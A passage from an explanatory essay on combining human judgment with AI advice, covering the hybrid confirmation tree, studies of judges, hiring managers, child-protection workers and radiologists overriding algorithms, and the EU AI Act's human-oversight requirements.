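In six of the datasets, people had answered on their own before they saw the AI's advice, so judging first is not enough to explain the tree's advantage. The main difference is that a new person settles the disagreement, rather than someone who has already taken a side.

People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each method then reached the right answer.

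| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Reviewers ended up right | 34% | 80% |
| Tiebreakers were right | 71% | 47% |

Reviewers usually kept their own answers, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Tiebreakers sided with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They rejected fewer than half of its wrong answers, probably because many of those cases were hard for people too. But the AI was right in most disagreements, so judging first and settling disagreements afterwards gained more correct answers than it lost.

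The more-than-half rule can be used to estimate roughly how much these overrides helped or hurt. The estimate uses Berger and colleagues' rounded averages, though they don't make this calculation themselves, and it assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares. In 100 cases, reviewers would reject about 10.4 wrong answers from the AI and 13.9 right ones. Only 43% of their overrides would be right, and their accuracy would be about 3.5 points below the AI's. Tiebreakers would reject about 6.1 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones, so they would be about as accurate as the AI. The 3.5-point difference between the two methods is close to the simple average of the measured gains.

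The paper's direct comparison with the AI alone is consistent with this. The tree narrowed the gap where reviewers did worse than the AI and extended their lead where they did better. So although the tree broke even with the AI on average, it beat the AI on some datasets and not on others. An organisation that could let the AI decide by itself would have gained little accuracy overall from using the tree.

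### Poor judgment or too much resistance?

Reviewers could fall behind the AI because they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or because they resist its advice in general. To separate these explanations, Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory. Let HR be the share of right advice that people adopt after disagreeing with it, and FAR the share of wrong advice that they adopt after disagreeing with it. Discrimination ability (d′) and response bias (c) are then

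d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means people can't tell right advice from wrong. They tend to reject advice when c is positive and accept it when c is negative.

HR and FAR cover only disagreements, whereas h and f count all advice. To get h, multiply 1 − FAR by the share of wrong advice that people initially disagree with. To get f, multiply 1 − HR by the share of right advice that they initially disagree with. The average rates above give these values:

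| | Reviewers | Tiebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (h) | 45% | 27% |
| Right advice rejected (f) | 18% | 8% |
| h/f | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Discrimination ability (d′) | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The AI was right 77% of the time on average, so for overrides to help, people had to override wrong advice at more than about 3.3 times the rate at which they overrode correct advice (h/f). Reviewers fell short of that ratio, and tiebreakers just about reached it.

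Reviewers and tiebreakers were almost equally good at discrimination, meaning agreeing with the AI when it was right and disagreeing when it was wrong. Tiebreakers never saw the advice, so their figures only describe how often their answers matched the AI's. If reviewers had kept their own discrimination ability but had the tiebreakers' response bias (their overall tendency to agree with the AI), they would have finished about 0.3 points below the AI instead of 3.5. Berger and colleagues blame both poor discrimination and too little reliance on advice. These averages suggest that poor discrimination limits both methods, while resistance to advice explains most of the difference between them.

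Averages can hide differences between tasks. For the fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so reviewers could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. For the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and reviewers had little general bias, so they could have caught up only by becoming much better at telling right advice from wrong. Overall, the model correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

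An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers one reason for the resistance. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. GPT-4o was right about 73.3% of the statements, but participants gave its estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. The paper estimates that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

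Professionals may resist for a different reason. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and Salz (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. With the tree, nobody has to work out how much weight the AI deserves.

### Do explanations close the gap?

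Four of the ten datasets included versions in which people received help with judging the AI's answers, such as highlighted words or similar examples. These 16 versions added another 50,390 decisions. Berger and colleagues found that the tree did better than 11 of the versions, about as well as two and worse than three.

This result is weaker than it sounds. In three of the tree's 11 wins, including those with its largest leads, people saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, so they had no recommendation to accept or reject. In four others, the probability that the tree was better by more than one percentage point was only 51% to 55%.

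All three defeats involved the fake hotel reviews:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Tree compared with reviewing advice (points) |
|---|---|
| A statement of how accurate the AI was | −6.0 |
| A heatmap of influential words | −4.1 |
| Similar examples | −1.2 |

The most successful alternative to the tree told people how accurate the AI was, instead of explaining its individual answers. This gave them a good reason to accept more of its advice. The tree depended on tiebreakers who did little better than chance. By the calculation used for the fact-checkers, two people who are each right 51% of the time and an AI that is right 87% of the time would together be right only about 70% of the time.

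The 109 clinicians who diagnosed skin cancer were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice, and the tree remained about 3 points ahead.

### When does the tree beat the AI alone?

The tree overturns the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. Let r be each person's accuracy and p the AI's, and suppose that all errors are independent. The tree corrects the AI when the AI is wrong and both people are right, and spoils its answer when the AI is right and both people are wrong. It therefore beats the AI if

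(1 − p) × r² > p × (1 − r)².

Rearranged, the condition is

(r / (1 − r))² > p / (1 − p).

The square of a person's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds. Berger and colleagues don't state this condition, but it follows from their formula for the tree's accuracy. A person who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. The square is 5.44, so the AI's accuracy must be below about 84.5%.

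| Accuracy of each person | The tree beats the AI alone while the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 98.8% |

Above these limits, the tree makes worse decisions than the AI alone. If two people are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 95% of the time, the tree would be right 88.9% of the time.

The tree replaces one member of a three-person vote with an AI, so it beats that vote whenever the AI is more accurate than each person. If people are right 70% of the time, the tree beats both the AI and the human vote only when the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%. Small improvements in people's accuracy widen this range considerably, because the upper limit, expressed as odds, is the square of the odds that a person is right.

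### When people and the AI share mistakes

Real judgments are seldom independent. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. In their model, the AI and the second person sometimes reach the same answer as the first person for the same reason. Their formulas give these results for two 70%-accurate people and an 80%-accurate AI:

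| | People's judgments are independent | People's judgments overlap (kappa = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is independent of the first person | 82.6% | 78.8% |
| AI overlaps with the first person (kappa = 0.3) | 80.3% | 77.2% |

In this example, a moderate overlap between the two people is enough to bring the tree below the AI's 80%, so the squared-odds limits are optimistic.

The paper also tested the tree on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and political forecasts. The tree was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, even for rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than individual people.

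The AIs' accuracy varied widely. The rearrest model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one 72% of the time, compared with 89% and 90% for the two sets of skin images and 95% for the deepfake detector.

The tree looked much better against people alone, beating a three-person vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points and also beating votes by 15 people. Adding people helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes, and in five of the six datasets people's judgments overlapped more with one another's than with the AI's.

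### What does the second person add, and at what cost?

The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person vote in which the third person is consulted only to break a tie. But across the ten datasets, it needed an average of 34 more judgments per 100 cases than a system in which one person reviews AI advice. It also produced 3.4 more right answers per 100 cases, or about one for every ten extra judgments. For the beer reviews, each additional right answer took more than 100 extra judgments.

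The comparison with reviewing was also unequal, because the tree had a second person in a third of cases while reviewers worked alone. A second reviewer who saw the AI's advice might have helped too, but this couldn't be tested with the datasets.

The choice of tiebreaker makes a large difference. Berger and colleagues took five studies in which the same people had worked with and without AI advice, and divided those people into three groups by their accuracy without it. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with the first person reviewing AI advice.

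| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A clinic could let junior doctors judge every case and save its best specialist for the disputed ones, but it probably shouldn't expect gains this large. The researchers seem to have ranked people on the same answers they then used in the tree, so some of the strong tiebreakers may just have been lucky on those cases.

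The tree can also favour one kind of error over another. Most AIs give a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as a "yes". If a clinic sets that threshold very low, the AI reports cancer in every case, and the tree clears a patient only if both doctors do. If the clinic sets the threshold very high, the tree reports cancer only if both doctors suspect it.

### What if the AI is bad?

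In the tree, the AI has a full vote. If it answered at random, two people who are each right 70% of the time would do no better together than either would alone.

*The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a safer arrangement with spinal X-rays from two clinical trials. Readers scored each X-ray for disease damage. The AI was only moderately good, averaging 65% accuracy across the four possible grades. In one version, its score counted towards the final result, much as its vote does in the tree. In the other, its score was used only to decide whether a second person should read the X-ray. This happened when the AI disagreed with the first person, and a third person settled any disagreement between the first two.

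| | Patients needing a second human reader | Patients needing arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, no AI | 100% | 49% |
| AI's score counts | 0% | 60% |
| AI serves only as an alarm | 60% | 39% |

All three methods gave average damage scores of about 10. When the researchers replaced the AI with random scores, the average rose to 18.9 in the version that counted those scores. The alarm version still gave reliable results, but it no longer saved any work.

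The same arrangement would protect the fact-checkers from a bad AI, but they would gain less from a good one. With a coin-tossing AI, using it only as an alarm would give 74.2% accuracy, compared with 70% for the tree. With an 80%-accurate AI, the alarm would give 80.5%, compared with 82.6% for the tree. Using the AI only as an alarm is sensible for an organisation that hasn't yet established how accurate its AI is.

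### Would it work with real groups?

No one in these datasets used the tree. The researchers recombined answers from people who didn't know that anyone would compare them with an AI's or a colleague's. In practice, the first person might take less care if a colleague will settle disputes. A tiebreaker would know that each case was disputed and might look harder, or might tire after many difficult cases. A tiebreaker who learned which answer came from the AI would also judge much less independently. The tree also leaves out discussion, which may have helped the groups that solved logic puzzles.

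The figures for reviewers have weaknesses too. Berger and colleagues observed individuals' responses to advice in six datasets, but inferred them in the other four by comparing people who received advice with people who didn't. The endoscopists gave their two diagnoses at least two weeks apart, so some may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

Asking people to answer first doesn't keep their judgments independent if they can revise their answers after seeing the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessments and then moved about halfway towards the AI's, on average. They did so whether the advice improved their answers or made them worse, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. To get the benefits of judging first and settling disagreements afterwards, an organisation would have to record each person's first answer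 and prevent them from changing it.

### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

Reviewing AI advice and using the tree both require a person to look at every case. Agarwal and colleagues tested an alternative in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. People made 80,000 assessments in this experiment, which was live, unlike the tests of the tree.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
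|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The last two arrangements were the most accurate, and people had to check fewer than half of the statements. Showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases made almost no difference. Agarwal and Salz reached a similar conclusion for radiology, where the best arrangement gave cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

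The researchers also calculated the accuracy of the best statistical combination of each person's assessment and the AI's. It was 75.3%, barely above the figure in the last row. This doesn't rule out a benefit from the tree, because people had already seen the AI's estimate when they made those assessments, and the calculation didn't include a second person. If everyone's errors were independent, a tree with these people and GPT-4o would be right 78.9% of the time, though shared mistakes would lower that figure.

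A better AI removes most of this potential. Agarwal and colleagues projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the model alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The projected accuracy was 83.0% if people reviewed its estimates, and 86.7% if they decided only the 13.9% of cases where it was least certain.

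Under the squared-odds condition, people who are right 68.9% of the time can use the tree to improve on an AI only if the AI's accuracy is below about 83.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the tree would reach at most 84.5%, which is higher than the projection for reviewing but lower than the AI alone. The model may also be better than its score suggests, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

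## Does human override help in practice, especially when the AI is more accurate?

The projection for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which people who reviewed its estimates did worse than the model alone, is consistent with earlier research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, the human-AI combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

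That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone.

One of the studies shows both results with an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
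| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust an AI. A rough calculation supports this. If each question had two possible answers and people's errors were independent of the AI's, they would disagree on 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. To reach the accuracies in the last column, people must have settled about 60% of the disagreements over reviews correctly, and about 86% of those over birds. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69% of the disagreements over reviews correctly.

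All of these experiments used systems from before mid-2023. In the 2026 update on generative AI, the average shortfall was larger, at 0.35 standard deviations, though it falls to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The update also found that combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments differed in other ways too, so these features are more ideas for future experiments than established causes.

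People and the AI see the same text when they judge a hotel review. At work, people often have information the algorithm lacks, which could make their overrides more valuable. Studies of courts, employers and child-protection agencies have tested whether this information makes overrides more valuable in practice.

### Judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. It was a simple points system, but it predicted misconduct about as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases, rejecting 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

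It is hard to tell whether such overrides are right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if the judge had released him. The economists used the fact that the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score fell below a given level, and their cases showed how often such defendants get into trouble when free. The economists extrapolated from these judges to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did, starting with the lowest scores.

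Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The judges had information that the algorithm lacked. The report on each defendant described the charges in detail, gave the person's address or noted that they were homeless, and sometimes included a court officer's warning about mental illness or a threat to a witness. The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so they seem to have used such information well. In a survey, they put more weight than the others on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

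The less accurate judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing about one defendant who had been out on bail and faced a new charge of serious violence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low risk scores. The change had no detectable effect on misconduct.

The finding that 10% of judges add value by overriding the algorithm is hard to turn into a policy of letting only those judges override, because a court could not easily identify them. Good and bad judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, and most estimates of individual judges' results were too imprecise to rely on.

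### Managers and a hiring test

Hiring managers have even more private information, since they meet the applicants. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers also read résumés and interviewed applicants, and could hire whomever they preferred.

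The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms paid for weeks of training. The test helped predict this but was far from perfect. Among people who had left, those rated green had stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

Managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions because of something they learned in interviews, those who made more should have hired people who stayed longer.

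The firms' data show who was hired but not who received an offer, so some apparent exceptions must be cases in which every green applicant turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking only at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the result held. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. The green applicants among them stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom the manager had hired first. They also stayed 4% longer than yellow applicants hired first, but that difference could be chance.

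The available data on output per hour gave no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for better workers. The study compares managers with one another, so it can't show that every exception was a mistake. Some managers may have made a few good exceptions and many bad ones.

### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

Overrides look more useful in child protection. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, an algorithm has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. At the highest levels, the screen labels an investigation mandatory, and workers need a supervisor's approval to decline it. According to an internal report, the tool had a 72% chance of scoring a randomly chosen high-risk child above a randomly chosen low-risk one.

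A computer fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores, most of them only slightly wrong. This created a test that no researcher could ethically have set up. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had done in a set of 11,802 reports.

When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, hotline workers chose to investigate about 30% of cases whose score was correct or too high, and almost 60% of cases whose score was too low. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, so the hotline workers had found families who needed help.

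Workers were less successful when the tool exaggerated the risk. They declined 34% of all investigations labeled mandatory on the screen, and 43% of those mislabeled as mandatory. Among scores below the highest, there was no clear sign that they noticed the exaggerated ones.

Besides seeing the score, these workers had heard the caller's account, which the algorithm didn't use, and could look up the family's correct records in the county's database. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. A new worker who has never done it without the score might not do as well.

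The workers did not ignore the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct scores made investigation mandatory, compared with 58% of equivalent cases before. This difference matters because ignoring the scores altogether would also have led to decisions that followed the true risk more closely than the wrong scores did. The workers seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several.

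### When a team sees the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) is a randomised trial with real groups, also in child protection. In the Colorado county where it took place, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They must agree unanimously on which families to visit and can visit only about 30%.

In a 17-month trial covering 4,681 children, the researchers randomly decided whether a team could see an algorithm's score for a family. Teams that saw the score were free to ignore it. The algorithm predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, mainly from the family's history with the agency. Given one child who would enter care and one who would not, it ranked the first higher 76% of the time. It had no access to the current allegation, which the teams had just heard read aloud.

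Children whose scores were available to the team later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Very severe harm, in the worst 1% of cases, fell by about 60%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The teams achieved this by choosing different families within each level of risk, not by following the algorithm. They visited children with high scores no more often than before, and the total number of visits didn't change. Judging from the teams' notes, the score seems to have helped by changing what they discussed. With a score on the screen, they more often discussed who had custody of the children and, in families with a longer record, what was new in the report. The benefit was concentrated in cases that the teams described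 in their notes as uncertain, that took a long time to discuss, or that involved a child who had recently been in hospital.

Cases with the highest possible score are the most direct test of the teams' overrides. Among children with that score whom teams chose not to visit, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above normal when teams couldn't see the score, but only 0.1 above normal when they could. So teams that could see the score were mostly right to overrule the algorithm, though the difference between the two groups is uncertain (p = 0.070).

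The law did not allow the researchers to test whether the algorithm would have done even better by itself, so they estimated this from the children whose scores the teams had not seen, making assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The teams with the score still came out slightly ahead under realistic assumptions, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone, but the evidence for this is considerably weaker than the evidence that the score improved the teams' decisions.

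The teams had another advantage that a measure of harm leaves out. At the same overall rate of visits, the algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers without the algorithm did, and there was no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children any further. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that in Allegheny County, too, the tool alone would have made more racially unequal decisions than the workers did.

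The trial had no individuals working alone, so it can't show how much the teams' discussions contributed. Larger teams seemed to gain more from the score, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Radiologists who count evidence twice

Having extra information is not enough if people combine it badly with the AI's. In an experiment, Agarwal and Salz gave radiologists AI predictions for some cases and, separately, background information on the patient that the AI didn't have. The background information made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and double-counted the evidence they shared with the AI.

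*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people gave an AI too little weight when it offered a recommendation instead of a probability.

Double-counting evidence can make a person far too confident. Suppose one patient in five with a certain cough has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that multiplies the odds by six, making them 6 to 4, or 60%. The AI has analysed the same shadow and also reports 60%. Its report adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 60%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 4, or 90%.

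The same person can make both errors, giving the AI too little weight when it has detected something she missed and too much when it repeats what she already saw.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how double-counting affects decisions as AI improves. In the model, a person who correctly combines her own judgment with the AI's advice always improves on the AI alone, however accurate it becomes, because she has at least a little information that it lacks. If she double-counts the evidence they share, her decisions with the AI's help become less accurate than the AI's own once its accuracy passes a certain level. When the two rely on nearly the same evidence, this happens as soon as the AI is more accurate than she is.

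This helps to explain why the child-protection teams did well. The algorithm summarised the family's past and the team had heard about its current situation, so there was less evidence to count twice. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same image share much more of their evidence.

### A screening trial that divided the work

Even so, AI can help radiologists when the work is reorganised. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

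In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings while they read. The AI never cleared a woman or recalled her for tests by itself, but its score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read.

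The AI was useful for this but not reliable enough to work alone. In a separate study of past mammograms from Norway, the same version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, summarises the other results. With AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do, or about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women both with and without AI. It found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it.

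The AI group had 12% fewer cancers appear between screenings, but this difference could be due to chance. These figures imply that, per 1,000 women, the AI group had about 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer found between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next appointment. Some might never have caused any, although the panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

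MASAI shows that results can improve a lot while a person stays in charge of every decision. This also fits the 2026 finding that people and AI do better when they handle different parts of a task. The trial doesn't show whether radiologists were right to overrule the AI, because it compared two complete systems and had no AI-only group.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and added the AI as a third reader whose results they could not see. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting for discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than two radiologists alone. The AI could flag a case but people could dismiss the flag, much as in the safer arrangement for spinal X-rays.

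### What happens as AI improves?

The algorithms in the bail, hiring and child-protection studies were simple statistical tools. People in a growing number of fields now have to judge advice from systems that are at least as good as they are.

AI has improved especially quickly at forecasting. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the website Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points. The models that Spiro tested were far less accurate than the Metaculus community, so it was usually a good idea for an experienced forecaster to override them, but that is no longer a safe assumption with the best bots.

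*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared a Google AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 British mammograms. Of the cancers that came to light over the next 39 months, the AI detected 54.1% and the first reader 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. A hospital that let the first reader freely dismiss the AI's alarms might miss some of the extra cancers the AI detected, but it would also avoid some needless recalls.

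Because the more-than-half rule gets stricter as AI improves, there is a limit to how accurate an AI can be before a person's overrides stop helping. In terms of h and f, the shares of wrong and right advice that the person rejects, the limit is

h / (h + f).

The endoscopists, with h = 42% and f = 5%, would improve on any AI that is right less than about 89% of the time. The ECG readers, with h = 29% and f = 17%, would improve on one only if it were right less than 63% of the time. These limits assume that h and f stay the same as the AI improves. A better AI's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which would lower h, but people may also learn to reject less of its correct advice, which would lower f.

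Human overrides can help more when people and the AI are equally accurate on average, as in forecasting, than when the AI is far more accurate, provided that people can recognise the questions the AI gets wrong.

### What does European law require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This requirement applies whether or not people are more accurate than the AI. The oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

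Overseers must be able to override the system's output, understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which is specifically named in the article. These requirements apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is closer to the hybrid confirmation tree than to ordinary review, though the two people check the AI's answer instead of judging without seeing it.

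These duties have not yet taken effect. According to *The National Law Review* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The law gives people the power to override, but it sets no standard for how well they must use it. A company could meet the design requirements with overseers who reject as much correct advice as incorrect advice.

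### Can people do what the law expects?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes, which people mostly can't do. He argued that such policies can fail to help and can also do harm, because they reassure the public about a faulty algorithm and let the agency that bought it and the company that sold it blame the person assigned to oversee it.

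The bail study supports Green's first point about as strongly as a single study can. The judges were experienced and had a clear legal goal and extra information, yet most still overruled the algorithm badly. The child-protection studies suggest that the problem isn't universal. Defenders of human oversight can also reply that accuracy is only part of its purpose.

Their first reply is that a person who makes the final decision can explain it and answer for it, which an algorithm cannot do. But advice from an algorithm may itself weaken this accountability. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that judges are more willing to take a risk when they can point to the algorithm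 if something goes wrong.

Stronger public pressure doesn't necessarily make people use an algorithm better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Afterwards they returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed throughout. The pressure seems to have made judges choose the decision that was easiest to defend.

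A second reply is that people should be able to contest decisions about themselves. They may know facts that the algorithm was never given, and someone must have the power to act on those facts. In the Colorado county, for example, the score relied mainly on a child's history with the agency, but state law required an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no such history.

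However, giving people the power to override an algorithm doesn't guarantee that they will listen to those affected by the decision. In the bail court, judges generally made up their minds from the written report before they saw the defendant. The hearings usually lasted less than fiveminutes and the judge typically asked no questions, so a defendant with a good reason for the judge to overrule the algorithm had little chance to give it.

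The third reply is that average accuracy treats all errors as equal, when a few may be far more serious than the rest. Suppose that accepting a piece of wrong advice does harm C, and rejecting a piece of right advice does harm D. Overrides then reduce harm if the share of them that are right, a, satisfies

a > D / (C + D).

When C and D are equal, this is the more-than-half rule. If missing a child in danger is 20 times as bad as visiting a family unnecessarily, an override that leads to a visit is worthwhile even if it is right only one time in 21.

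This reply is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can also account for the greater harm of missing a dangerous case by setting the algorithm to recommend visits at a lower level of risk. People would still have the same task of finding the dangerous cases that fall below that level.

The argument is more convincing for failures that nobody anticipated. Lowering the threshold in Allegheny County would not have corrected scores that the tool calculated from missing data. When researchers connected the Google mammography system to 12 working clinics, without letting it affect patients, its scores followed a different pattern than in the earlier data, so the researchers had to reset its threshold. Accuracy measured before deployment does not reflect either kind of problem.

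Whether people notice such a failure depends on what other information they can see. The Allegheny workers could open the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if the tool had also displayed the data behind each score, workers might have discovered the fault. But they might have trusted that display, stopped looking at the records, and so missed more children at risk.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it as intended before relying on them to do so. On the evidence so far, the Colorado agency could make a reasonable case for letting its teams overrule the score. The bail court would first have to find a way to improve its judges' overrides or to identify the few judges whose overrides already help.
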